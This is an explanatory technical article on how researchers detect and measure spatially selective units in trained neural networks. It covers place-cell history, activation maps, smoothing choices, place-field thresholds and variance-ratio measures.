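# Finding spatially selective units in trained neural networks

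## Spatially selective units and the questions asked about them

A spatially selective unit is an element of a neural network whose output depends on position, such as where a simulated agent stands in a maze or how far into a text a word comes. Researchers have found such units in networks that navigate, in language models and even in networks that only classify photographs. The idea and most of its vocabulary come from neuroscience, where recordings from rats around 1970 revealed nerve cells that fired when the animal was in one part of its surroundings and were mostly silent elsewhere. Similar units are fairly easy to find in artificial networks, and most of the methods in this field exist for the much harder task of working out what their presence means.

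### Units and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that describe, for example, the colours an agent's sensors pick up or the words of a sentence. Each layer consists of units. In the simplest case, a unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs of the last layer are good predictions or good moves. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should respond to, so researchers have to find out.

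Recurrent networks and transformers come up often. In a recurrent network, a hidden layer also receives its own activations from the previous time step, which gives the network a memory. A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols), and each layer can use what earlier layers computed for earlier tokens. For each token, the transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

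Suppose a simulated agent wanders around a square room for 10,000 steps while researchers log the activation of one hidden unit. If the unit averages 0.9 in the north-east corner and 0.1 everywhere else, its activation depends on position. The averages drawn on a floor plan form the unit's activation map. The corner is its place field, a connected region where the unit is clearly more active than elsewhere. Averaging over visits can hide the effect of other variables, such as the direction the agent faces. The unit might output 0.9 on every visit to the corner, or it might output 1.8 there when the agent faces east and 0 when it faces west, which also averages 0.9 if the agent faces each way equally often. Neuroscientists call this kind of dependence on several variables at once mixed selectivity.

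### Place cells and their names

Mixed selectivity appears in the earliest work on spatially selective units. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) used fine electrodes to record 76 units, their term for the nerve cells they could pick out, in the hippocampal region of 23 rats. The rats walked, ate, groomed and slept on a platform of 24 by 36 cm during the recordings. Eight units responded only or most strongly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing in a particular direction. Another 21 varied with the animal's movements, 14 with its arousal or attention, and two with its expectations. The experimenters found no consistent explanation for the remaining 31.

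Eight cells out of 76 is weak evidence for a map, and even the clearest of the eight fired only when the rat faced in certain directions at one part of the platform while an experimenter held it lightly but firmly across the back. Switching off the lights abolished the response. According to Burgess (2014), in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, O'Keefe was encouraged that the last seven cells he recorded were all spatial, which suggested that the electrodes had finally reached the right spot. He named them place cells. Later recordings supported him. In two hippocampal areas, most of the principal cells that are active in a given environment fire at a high rate in a small part of it and are silent elsewhere. Sceptics asked whether the cells might be responding to local smells. O'Keefe showed that distant landmarks controlled where the cells fired, and that the firing persisted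 after those landmarks were removed.

Researchers later found other cell types. A head-direction cell fires whenever the animal faces a certain direction, wherever it is. A border cell fires when the animal is close to a boundary of its environment or, in some cases, at a set distance from one. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

Modellers soon used the same names for units in their models. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a layered model on the views of a simulated animal, without giving it the animal's location, and found that the type of "cell" that developed depended only on how the animal moved. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track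 location in two-dimensional arenas from velocity signals alone, and obtained grid-like, border-like and band-like units. More recently, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a single recurrent network that develops both grid and place fields.

Names such as "place cell" are borrowed from neuroscience by analogy between a unit's activation and a nerve cell's firing rate. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues make this analogy explicit and build their network so that activations, like firing rates, cannot be negative. Many other networks allow negative activations. A "place cell" in an artificial network is therefore a unit whose activation map resembles the firing map of a biological place cell, and the name is not evidence that the unit does the same job.

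### Where an agent stands, where a token stands, where an object appears

"Position" means different things in different studies. In the case closest to the rat experiments, it means the location of an agent. In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig (2020) sent an agent through a T-shaped maze with randomly coloured walls. A recurrent network of 380 units received the colours visible in four directions, plus an occasional cue tone, and learned to predict the next colours. Although the network never received the agent's coordinates, individual units developed well-isolated place fields that together covered the maze. Jude and Hennig defined a place field as a set of adjoining locations where a unit's average activation exceeded 30% of its peak.

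In a text, a token's position is its index, such as first or five-hundredth. A unit would be selective for position if it output a large number on the first token of every text, whatever that token was, and a number near zero on all later tokens.

Agent position and token position can occur in the same network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a string of turns such as "N NW NE". The taxi can pass the same intersection on its fifth turn and again on its fiftieth, so the same place on the map can occur at different places in the sequence. In some set-ups, the two kinds of position are hard to separate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) described a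 grid world to a language model in text, with exactly one token for each square. If the grid size and the surrounding prompt stay fixed, the agent's square determines the index of the token that marks it, so a unit sensitive to either would look sensitive to both.

In an image, position means where something appears. A unit in an early layer of an image classifier may respond only to a vertical edge in the upper left. The patch it responds to is its receptive field, a term from the study of vision. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had to rule out this kind of selectivity. In the visual cortex above the hippocampus, they regularly found cells that responded when a striped card moved through one part of the visual field, but their clearest spatial unit had no such field. No single object in the room was large enough to stay on the same part of the rat's retina while the rat turned through the directions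 in which the unit fired. The same problem arises for an artificial agent with a camera, because a unit that detects a window in the upper left of the image will be active only at the spots from which the window appears there.

### Prediction, readout and use

A claim that a network "represents position" may concern any of three questions: whether position predicts a unit's activation, whether position can be read out from the activations, and whether the network uses that information when it acts.

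To test how well position predicts a unit's activation, researchers average the activation at each position and calculate how much of the unit's variation the averages account for, for instance with the variance ratio. To test readout, they train a decoder, a separate and often linear model, to infer position from the activations of many units, and check it on samples that it did not see in training.

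The answers can differ sharply. Suppose a room has 100 squares, and a unit outputs 1 on one square and 0 on the other 99. The unit's activation can be predicted perfectly from the square, but an activation of 0 still leaves 99 possible squares.

The opposite case matters more in practice. Let *p* be 0 or 1 according to which half of a corridor the agent is in, let *h* be −1 or +1 according to its heading, and let all four combinations be equally common. Unit A outputs *p* + 3*h* and unit B outputs 3*h*. Position contributes only 0.25 of A's variance of 9.25, less than 3%, and B does not depend on position at all. But A − B = *p*, so a decoder that subtracts B from A always identifies the correct half. A search that tests units one at a time would probably discard both.

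A trained network can encode location without having a separate unit for each place. *From Text to Space* (2025) searched a language model on a grid-world task for units tied to particular squares, as place cells are tied to places, and found none. It did find units that followed the agent's x or y coordinate, including 258 for y, and others that marked whether the agent was on a border square. The taxi transformer's residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token, too few to give each of the 4,516 intersections researchers identified its own unit in any one layer. A decoder that compared whole patterns of activation still named the current intersection correctly 99.7% of the time on new rides.

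Information that can be read out perfectly may still have no effect on the network's behaviour. To test for an effect, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablating a unit (removing its contribution) or by replacing the network's information about one place with information about another. Beckmann and colleagues ran a replacement test on pairs of intersections that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's activation pattern at a middle layer and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then produced the move that would have been right from the substituted intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases with the pattern of a random intersection.

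Arghal and colleagues got a less clear answer. From the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, their decoder reconstructed a rough map of the grid, and its estimates of the agent's location were off by less than two squares on average. But the model's moves did not change when they swapped in activations from altered grids at a single layer, at the kind of token the decoder had read. The moves changed only when they swapped activations at all layers at once, and only at the grid's tokens or just before the model's answer. The model often reached the goal, so it must have used some information about position, but the experiment, which Arghal and colleagues call preliminary, does not show that it used the information their decoder found.

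High selectivity doesn't reliably show that the network uses a unit, either. In the recurrent network of *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016), the hidden units with the strongest connections to the output tended to be the less spatially selective ones. Connection strength is only an indirect sign of influence, but the result is a reason not to assume that the units with the clearest spatial maps contribute most to the output.

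Researchers studied the same questions in rats with other tools. O'Keefe's single-cell recordings addressed prediction. As Burgess recounts, Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton later addressed readout by recording enough place cells at once to reconstruct where the rat was. To test use, O'Keefe and Richard Morris lesioned the hippocampus and found that the rats were worse at finding a platform hidden under opaque water. A lesion is less precise than the interventions possible in an artificial network, because it removes the place cells along with everything around them.

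### What an internal map would have to do

Interpretability researchers look for spatial units mainly because they take them as evidence that a network holds an internal map, or more broadly a model of its surroundings. Behaviour alone often cannot show whether it does. When Vafa and colleagues first tested the taxi transformer in 2024, they reconstructed the street map implied by its routes. The map was tangled, and they concluded that the model was far from recovering Manhattan's layout. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. The errors arose because the model sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on that map.

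The distinction also matters for safety. Arghal and colleagues want to know whether an agent that fails is pursuing another goal or pursuing the right goal with a wrong picture of the world. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the map the researchers decoded from the model. Some of that is presumably chance, because with four moves available, a suboptimal move will sometimes happen to be optimal on an inaccurate map.

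A map requires more than activity that varies with position. A unit with a place field in one corner might be responding to the wallpaper there, and networks with random weights also contain place-like units. Even a genuine place unit carries no information about how its place relates to others. For O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, a map mattered because it let an animal get to a place from wherever it was, without depending on a particular route. An animal without a map would have to rely on rules such as turning left at the junction. They also proposed a mechanism in which activity for the current place, combined with a movement signal, triggers activity for the next place.

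Beckmann and colleagues ran a close variant of that test on the taxi model. They inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, supplied a move, and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct neighbour's for 76.6% of the streets they tested. They take two conditions for a map from the philosophical literature. A map's internal relations must match those of the territory, as the street test indicates, and the system must use the match, as the replacement test indicates. A linear decoder also recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the model's activation patterns, but the researchers say they have not shown that the model uses this geographic layout.

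Behaviour can still provide good evidence when the experimenter controls what the agent senses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), agents that sensed only their own motion reached about 95% of their goals in new environments and took shortcuts, which is difficult to explain by a memorised route. A rival explanation to an internal map is path integration, in which a system tracks its position by adding up its own movements. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to distinguish the two in transformers by erasing the network's record of past directions at successive layers and testing whether it can still complete the task. One model no longer needed the record by the eighth layer, which suggests that it had already combined its movements into an internal state that was sufficient on its own. Other models continued to depend on the record,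 as path integration would require. Either kind of model could contain units whose activation varies with position.

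## Recording activations and drawing an activation map

An activation map comes from a recording during which the network runs but does not learn. Researchers freeze the weights, send the agent along many trajectories, and save its position and the activations of a chosen layer at every time step. They then divide the floor into position bins, add up each unit's activations bin by bin, and divide each sum by the number of time steps the agent spent in that bin. If a unit outputs *a*ₜ at time step *t*, its map in bin *b* is

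*R*(*b*) = (sum of *a*ₜ over all steps *t* spent in *b*) ÷ *N*(*b*)

where *N*(*b*) is the number of those steps, or visits. A bin that the agent never entered has no average. Software marks it as NaN ("not a number"), and it should stay blank in the picture, because a zero there would look like a measurement.

Dividing the summed activations at each location by the number of visits corrects for occupancy. Suppose a unit outputs 0.5 on every step, and the agent spends 1,000 steps in a doorway and ten in a corner. The sums are 500 and 5, so a map of sums would show a strong response to the doorway. Dividing by the number of steps gives an average of 0.5 in both places.

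### The network during the recording

With frozen weights, every sample comes from the same network. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* instead adds samples to a running map during training, after rounding each position to the nearest bin. This avoids a separate test run, but the weights change while the map accumulates, so a unit whose field moved could end up with one blurred field or two separate fields. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed learning without mixing samples from different stages of training. They trained agents with rewards to find an invisible target in a small maze, froze a copy of each network at 36 points in training, and mapped each copy separately.

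The next choice is which layer to record. Liu and Borisyuk's network has layers of 64 units and splits into two branches, one that picks the next move and one that predicts future reward. They mapped the recurrent layer just before the split because it serves as the agent's memory and feeds both branches. Other layers can give quite different maps. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) reports that an agent's input units were active at only a few locations because they were designed that way, and that a later layer refined the pattern. The hidden units of a comparison agent with a standard recurrent layer had no localised fields. A sharp field near the input may therefore reflect the network's design more than what it learned.

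The inputs used during recording can also affect the maps. In *REMI*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) modelled the hippocampus and a neighbouring brain area with a recurrent network of 1,120 units. During training, they set a random share of the inputs and starting activations to zero, so that the network had to fill in the missing values. They kept this masking when recording the maps. Complete inputs or a blank starting state could have produced different maps from the same weights.

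### How the agent covers the floor

During a recording, the agent can choose its own moves or follow a path that the researchers generate. Letting it choose produces the situations in which the network normally works, but a skilled agent heads for the goal and leaves much of the floor unvisited. Liu and Borisyuk let their agents choose and recorded 100 episodes per frozen copy, 50 with a shortcut open and 50 with it closed, each lasting at most 200 steps. That gives at most 20,000 samples for a 30-by-30 grid, or about 22 per square on average, and fewer once an agent has learned to reach the target quickly.

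Wang and colleagues' sampling was far denser. They generated random paths that imitate a wandering rat, with momentum and a tendency to turn away from walls, in a simulated room 1 m square with bins of 1 cm. They ran 200 batches of 512 trajectories, each five seconds long, and report an average of 1,008 visits per location, with a standard deviation of 268. (They also say that five seconds is 250 time steps, but the visit count fits the 100 steps implied by the time step in their parameter table. At 100 steps, 102,400 trajectories give 10.24 million samples, or 1,024 for each of the 10,000 bins.)

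Each average becomes more precise as the number of visits grows. If a unit's activation at a fixed place varies with standard deviation *s* and the visits are independent, the average over *n* visits has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. This is about 3% of *s* for 1,008 visits and about 21% for 22 visits. The 3% is somewhat too low, because Wang and colleagues' agent moves only half a centimetre per step on average, so successive samples often fall in the same bin and are not independent.

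Covering the environment evenly also helps. Grieves (2023), in *Estimating neuronal firing density*, found that maps became significantly less accurate when a simulated rat's path was strongly biased towards a goal. Random paths avoid this bias, though they may put an agent in situations it would never reach by itself. If two agents each follow their own policy, differences between their maps may come partly from their routes. Replaying the same trajectories through both networks can control for this.

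Many researchers also require a minimum coverage. In *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*, Long and Zhang (2021) analysed a cell only if the rat had covered more than 80% of its 1 m square box. They also ignored spikes fired while the rat was moving at 2.5 cm per second or less, so that resting and grooming would not affect the map. For an artificial agent, the usual equivalent is to blank every bin with fewer than, say, ten visits. A high minimum removes unreliable averages but leaves more holes, mostly in places the agent tends to avoid.

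### Bin size and smoothing

Small bins show fine detail but contain few samples each, so their averages are noisy. Large bins give steadier averages but can hide a small field. Most researchers use fairly small bins and then smooth the map by replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights usually follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose standard deviation σ sets how far the smoothing reaches.

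The true map of a real nerve cell is unknown, so Grieves tested these choices on simulated cells. He generated rat-like paths through a box 1.2 m square, simulated three groups of 256 place cells with fields of different sizes, and measured how far each estimated map departed from the true one. Bins of about 80 mm worked acceptably without smoothing, but the best bins with smoothing were around 20 to 30 mm. His fitted equations for balancing accuracy against computing time give bins of about 30 mm and a σ of 35 mm for fields with a radius of 126 mm in a 16-minute recording. If the radius doubles, they give about 45 mm and 70 mm. For the smaller fields in a 64-minute recording, the values fall to about 10 mm and 5 mm.

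These numbers do not transfer directly to artificial units, because a nerve cell fires a limited number of spikes at partly random moments, while a network unit outputs a value at every step. More data should still allow smaller bins and less smoothing, and larger fields should still tolerate larger bins and more smoothing.

A kernel-weighted average does without hard bins. For each point *g* on a grid, every sample counts, with a weight that shrinks with its distance *d*ₜ from that point:

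*R*(*g*) = Σₜ *w*ₜ*a*ₜ ÷ Σₜ *w*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(−*d*ₜ² / 2σ²)

Liu and Borisyuk drew their maps this way. This keeps a sample's influence from jumping when the agent crosses an arbitrary line between two bins. However, the formula returns a value even for places the agent never went near, since distant samples still have some weight. Grieves notes that researchers typically blank any point more than a set distance, such as 50 mm, from the nearest sample.

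Walls can also distort the map. Liu and Borisyuk's maze has a long wall between a corridor at the top and the area below it, but they weight samples by straight-line distance, so samples from one side contribute to the map on the other. This makes a unit that distinguishes the two sides look less sharply tuned than it is. In such cases, Grieves recommends kernels that follow the shape of the environment.

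A fixed σ can also be too wide where the agent spent a lot of time and too narrow where it spent little. Adaptive smoothing draws a circle around each point and enlarges it until the radius reaches α/(*n*√*s*), where *n* is the number of position samples inside the circle, *s* is the number of spikes inside it, and α is a constant, which Long and Zhang set to 10,000. This formula needs a spike count, which a unit with continuous and possibly negative activations doesn't have. Adaptive binning is easier to apply to such a unit because the circle grows only until it contains a set amount of recording time, such as the one second used for flying bats. In Grieves' tests, adaptive binning was the method least sensitive to its settings. Almost any bin size below 50 mm worked, provided each circle contained more than half a second of data.

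### Smoothing before or after the division

Researchers can smooth the summed activations and the visits separately and then divide, or divide first and smooth the result. To see the difference, suppose an agent makes 20, 20, 10, 1, 0 and 20 visits to the six bins of a corridor, in order, and a unit's summed activations in those bins are 2, 4, 8, 1.2, 0 and 2. The smoothing gives each bin a weight of two and each neighbour a weight of one, and ignores positions beyond the ends of the corridor.

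| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Bin 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Map without smoothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | blank | 0.10 |
| Smoothed before dividing | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed after dividing, blank bin skipped | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.07 | blank | 0.10 |
| Smoothed after dividing, blank bin set to zero | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

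The highest value in the unsmoothed map comes from a single visit to bin 4. Smoothing before the division reduces that visit's influence because it weights each bin by its number of visits. Bin 4 becomes (8 + 2 × 1.2 + 0) ÷ (10 + 2 × 1 + 0), or 0.87, and most of that comes from the ten visits to bin 3. Smoothing after the division gives the single visit to bin 4 the same weight as the 20 visits to bin 2, so the peak remains, with a value of 1.07.

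However, smoothing first fills bin 5 with a value of 0.15, although the agent was never there. Researchers can avoid this by blanking unvisited bins again afterwards. According to Grieves, the vast majority of studies smooth first, and in his tests that order was less accurate only when the bins were very small.

The last row shows the result of replacing the missing value with zero. This lowers the average in bin 4 from 1.07 to 0.80 and gives the unvisited bin a value of 0.33. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026) describes this replacement for place-field detection, which needs a map without gaps, but excludes unvisited bins when normalising the maps for its other analyses. Zero is the lowest possible firing rate for a nerve cell, but it is the middle of the range for a unit whose activation runs from −1 to 1. If the surrounding values are negative,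 the replacement could create an apparent response.

If the same kernel smooths the sums and the visits, the result is the kernel-weighted average with each position rounded to the centre of its bin. Near a wall, part of the kernel falls outside the room, but the sums and the visits lose the same share, so the loss cancels in the division. With two different kernels, it doesn't fully cancel. *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry* (2026) uses a σ of 5 cm for spikes and 4 cm for occupancy, so it corrects each for the missing area before dividing. It also repeats the mapping over a range of smoothing widths to check that the maps are stable, which takes little extra work with an artificial network.

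### Blobs from pure noise

Smoothing can make a unit look spatial when it is not. If a unit's activation has nothing to do with position, its unsmoothed map looks like static, because each bin's average is off by an independent random amount. After smoothing, neighbouring bins share most of their samples and so have similar values. For a Gaussian kernel, the correlation between two bins at distance *d* becomes exp(−*d*²/4σ²). If σ is 12 bins, the correlation is 0.78 between bins 12 apart and still 0.37 between bins 24 apart. A map of 100 by 100 bins then has only about as much independent variation as five or six separate values (10,000 ÷ 4πσ²), so it shows a few broad blobs.

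Wang and colleagues used this effect on purpose to create artificial input cells whose activity varies with location. For each cell, they drew a random number for every square centimetre of the room, smoothed the numbers with a Gaussian about 12 cm wide, and rescaled the result to range from 0 to 1. Each cell kept the same map throughout, so its activity really did depend on location.

The blobs in a recorded map may come from sampling noise in that particular recording. Smoothing with a σ of 12 bins shrinks this noise by a factor of about 42, but rescaling the colours restores the full contrast. Blobs caused by noise would appear in different places in a second recording, so a quick check is to draw a separate map from each half of the data and compare the two. Long and Zhang did this for the cells they had classified as place cells and found an average correlation of 0.64 between the halves.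 Comparing the map with shuffled data is a more formal test.

### From the map to a place field

To count or measure place fields, researchers need a rule that separates a field from its background. In *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, every bin of a field must exceed a threshold. This threshold is often a share of the map's peak. Jude and Hennig used 30%, while Grieves used 20% and also required a connected region of more than 36 cm², so that a few noisy bins would not count as a field.

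Small changes to such a rule can change the result. For example, a unit might have average activations of 0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 along a corridor of eight bins. With a threshold of 20% of the peak, bins 2 to 7 form one wide field. At 30%, the dip in bin 5 falls below the threshold, leaving one field in bins 2 to 4 and another in bin 6. At 55%, only one field remains, in bins 2 and 3. A minimum size of two bins would remove the second field at 30%. About 26% of Long and Zhang's place cells had more than one field, and this share depends on their rule in the same way.

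A threshold relative to the peak also relies on the unit being close to zero outside its field. Most place cells are nearly silent there, but artificial units need not be. If a unit's average rises from 5 in most of the room to 6 in one corner, every bin exceeds 30% of the peak and the whole room counts as the field. Setting the threshold 30% of the way from the lowest value to the highest gives 5 + 0.3 × (6 − 5) = 5.3, which picks out the corner. However, this rule finds a field in almost any map, even one of smoothed noise, because every map has a lowest and a highest value.

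Some units are selective for a place because they become less active there. When Liu and Borisyuk sorted all their maps into 12 groups by similarity, the groups tended to form pairs, one roughly the inverse of the other. Units were about equally likely to fall into either group of a pair. A search for high activations alone would miss a unit whose activation is low in the goal corner and high everywhere else, although such a unit distinguishes the corner just as well as one with the opposite pattern.

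The choice of criterion can matter more than the exact threshold. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) compares four published methods on the same recordings from mice in a 200 cm virtual corridor. The methods classified 47.0%, 34.5%, 16.5% and 3.9% of the cells as place cells, and only 1.1% of the cells satisfied all four. The first three rely on spatial information, peak height, and the stability of the activity over the session. The strictest requires, among other things, that a cell have a connected field of suitable size and be active in it on at least 20% of the runs.

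Using simulated cells, for which the right answer was known, Grijseels and colleagues found that this strictness made the combined method miss every field narrower than 40 cm or wider than 160 cm, and detect far fewer cells with more than two fields. It was also the only one of the four methods that clearly needed many runs. Its detection rate rose until the mouse had made about 20 runs, then levelled off at 79%. However, it never misclassified a cell without a field, whereas up to about a quarter of the cells that the stability method accepted were false positives.

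### Colour scales and galleries

Most figures show activation maps as heatmaps, and the colour scale can hide how strong the tuning is. If each map's scale runs from its own minimum to its own maximum, a unit that varies between 0 and 5 looks the same as one that varies between 0.99 and 1.01. Liu and Borisyuk's standardisation, which gives every map a mean of zero and a variance of one, also removes this difference in strength, though it is useful for comparing the shapes of maps. Using one scale for all units preserves the difference, and weakly tuned units then appear almost uniform in colour. Long and Zhang scaled each map to its own range but printed the cell's peak and mean firing rate above it, so readers can still judge the strength. For units that can be negative, readers also need the minimum.

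Researchers sometimes also smooth a map more heavily for the figure than for the analysis. *Multiscale relevance and informative encoding in neuronal spike trains* uses a Gaussian with a σ of 8 for display, twice the width of the one it tests for estimating the maps, and reports this in its method description. Otherwise, readers would mistake the extra smoothness for a property of the cells.

A gallery shows only the units that the researchers picked. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents normalised heatmaps of a few units from a network for cooperating agents, including one tuned to the agent's own location and two tuned to its partner's. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) likewise shows spatial tuning in what its caption calls "selected units". If the tuning is real, such pictures establish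 that these kinds of units exist in the network, but not how common they are. In a large layer, some units can also appear tuned by chance. Among 500 maps of smoothed noise, some will have a single compact blob, and a figure showing only the best eight would look convincing.

A random sample is more informative about the layer. If a fifth of the units had place fields, a random sample of 20 would contain none only about 1% of the time, so 20 maps without a field would be good evidence that fields are rarer than that. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* labels one set of maps as randomly selected and another as examples, so readers know which set they can generalise from. Liu and Borisyuk chose their example maps to represent common types and included noisy ones. They also published the average map of each of their 12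 groups, and these averages together include every unit they mapped.

An activation map's caption should give each unit's peak, mean and minimum activation, the typical and lowest number of visits per bin, the bin size and the smoothing width. It should also state how the researchers chose the units and how many they chose from. Maps of eight units selected at random from 512 can look very similar to maps of the eight with the clearest fields, but only the random selection gives readers evidence about the other 504.

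## How much of a unit's activation position explains

Two units can have identical activation maps even if one outputs nearly the same number on every visit to a position and the other's output varies widely around its average there. The variance ratio, which statisticians call eta squared (η²), takes this variation into account. It is the share of a unit's total variance that comes from differences between positions.

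### Splitting the variance

A unit's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their overall mean, *m*. Let *p*(*b*) be the occupancy of bin *b*, meaning the share of samples that fall in it, and let *R*(*b*) be the unit's mean activation there, as in the activation map before smoothing. Any sample *a* from bin *b* then satisfies

*a* − *m* = (*a* − *R*(*b*)) + (*R*(*b*) − *m*)

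The sample's distance from the overall mean is its distance from the mean of its own bin, plus the distance of that bin's mean from the overall mean. Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of both distances and a cross term, 2(*a* − *R*(*b*))(*R*(*b*) − *m*). Within a bin, *R*(*b*) − *m* is the same for every sample, while *a* − *R*(*b*) averages to zero because *R*(*b*) is the bin's mean. The cross term therefore averages to zero, and what remains is the law of total variance:

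total variance = Σ *p*(*b*)(*R*(*b*) − *m*)² + Σ *p*(*b*)*s*²(*b*)

Here *s*²(*b*) is the variance among the samples in bin *b*. The sum over squared differences of means is the between-position variance, and the sum over *s*²(*b*) is the average within-position variance. The variance ratio is the between-position variance divided by the total, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent visits four places equally often. A unit's mean activations there are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and its variance within each place is 3. The overall mean is 1, so the squared distances of the four means from it are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which average 3. Adding the variance within places gives a total variance of 3 + 3 = 6, so position explains 3/6, or 0.5, of the variance.

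Variance within a position can come from another variable, such as heading, rather than from noise. For example, the unit's activation might be 1.73 above the position's average whenever the agent faces east and 1.73 below it whenever the agent faces west. If both headings are equally common at each position, the within-position variance is 1.73², or about 3. Position and heading together would then predict the activation perfectly, although position alone explains only half of the variance.

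Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the ratio. Units with different output ranges can therefore be compared, but the ratio doesn't show how much a unit varies. A unit whose between-position and within-position variances are both 0.003 would again have a ratio of 0.5, so it helps to report both variances alongside the ratio.

The derivation works only with unsmoothed means weighted by occupancy. If researchers weight every bin equally in the between-position variance but compute the total variance from the raw samples, the ratio is no longer a share and can exceed 1. For example, if the four-place unit has a within-position variance of 0.1 and the agent spends only 1% of its time in the fourth place, the equally weighted variance of the means is still 3, but the total variance of the samples is about 0.26, so the ratio is more than 11.

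### The same number as an R²

R² is the usual measure of how well a regression fits. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' average squared error to the variance of the quantity being predicted. A regression on position bins fits a separate constant to each bin, and the constant with the smallest squared error is the bin's mean activation. The average squared error is therefore the within-position variance. For the four-place unit, R² is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, the same as the variance ratio.

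A linear fit on coordinates is much more restrictive, because its predictions must rise or fall steadily across the room. If the four places lie in order along a corridor, the best line for means of 0, 0, 0 and 4 rises from −0.8 to 2.8. It explains 1.8 of the total variance of 6, so R² is 0.30. If the field is in the second place instead, the best line slopes slightly downwards and R² drops to 0.03. The variance ratio is 0.5 in both cases. For a round field at the centre of an evenly visited square room, the linear R² is zero.

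Bin means fit worse than a straight line when activation changes steadily within each bin. If a unit outputs the agent's exact distance along an evenly visited corridor, a linear fit has an R² of 1, but *k* equal bins give 1 − 1/*k*², or 0.94 for four bins. Bin means cannot fit worse on a grid where each square is its own bin, because they can reproduce any straight line.

*From Text to Space* used correlations to search for units tied to single squares or to coordinates. For a yes/no variable, such as whether the agent stands on a particular square, the squared correlation equals the variance ratio with two bins, one for that square and one for the rest of the grid. A correlation with y means that the activation tends to rise or fall from row to row, which a unit can do without having a field. A unit counted as reliable only if it passed the test in every text format that described the grid.

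### What researchers divide by

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) applied the variance ratio to a recurrent network that translates English into Spanish. It measured the share of a unit's total variance over the test set that is explained by the current word's position in the sentence, and then the share explained by the word's identity. Position explained 92% of the variance of unit 464, and word identity explained 10%. For unit 260, position explained 0.71% and word identity 94%.

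Unit 124 scored 77% for position and 48% for the word, which add up to 125%. The two shares can overlap because some words are more common at certain points in a sentence. If every sentence began with "The" and the word never appeared anywhere else, a unit that responded only to that word would score 100% on both. Word identity also divides the samples into many more bins than position does, and bins with few samples raise the score by chance. The comparison covered only the units that best matched units in separately trained networks, so their scores don't show how common position units are among all 500 in the layer.

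Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also divided by total variance, but used yes/no labels such as whether a token contains a digit. If a share β of the tokens has the label, their score is

1 − [(1 − β) × variance without the label + β × variance with the label] ÷ total variance

This is the variance ratio for two bins, where β is the occupancy of one bin. Gurnee and colleagues instead used mutual information to score units that respond to token position.

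Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation pattern into an overall mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the text it comes from, and a remainder. Their sample texts all have the same length, so each position occurs exactly once in every text. This balance makes the variances of position, text and remainder add up to the total, without the overlap in Bau and colleagues' scores.

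Song and Zhong report a ratio for a whole layer. It divides the largest spread of the position means along any direction by the largest spread of the activations along any direction. Averaged over layers, it is 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2 on the same collection of web texts. These are ratios of standard deviations, which are larger than the corresponding ratios of variances, so a layer with a ratio of 0.84 would have a variance ratio of about 0.71.

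*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines a signal-to-interference ratio, which divides the variance that a feature contributes to a neuron by the variance it leaves unexplained. If the feature is position, this ratio equals η²/(1 − η²) and has no upper limit. An η² of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, and an η² of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

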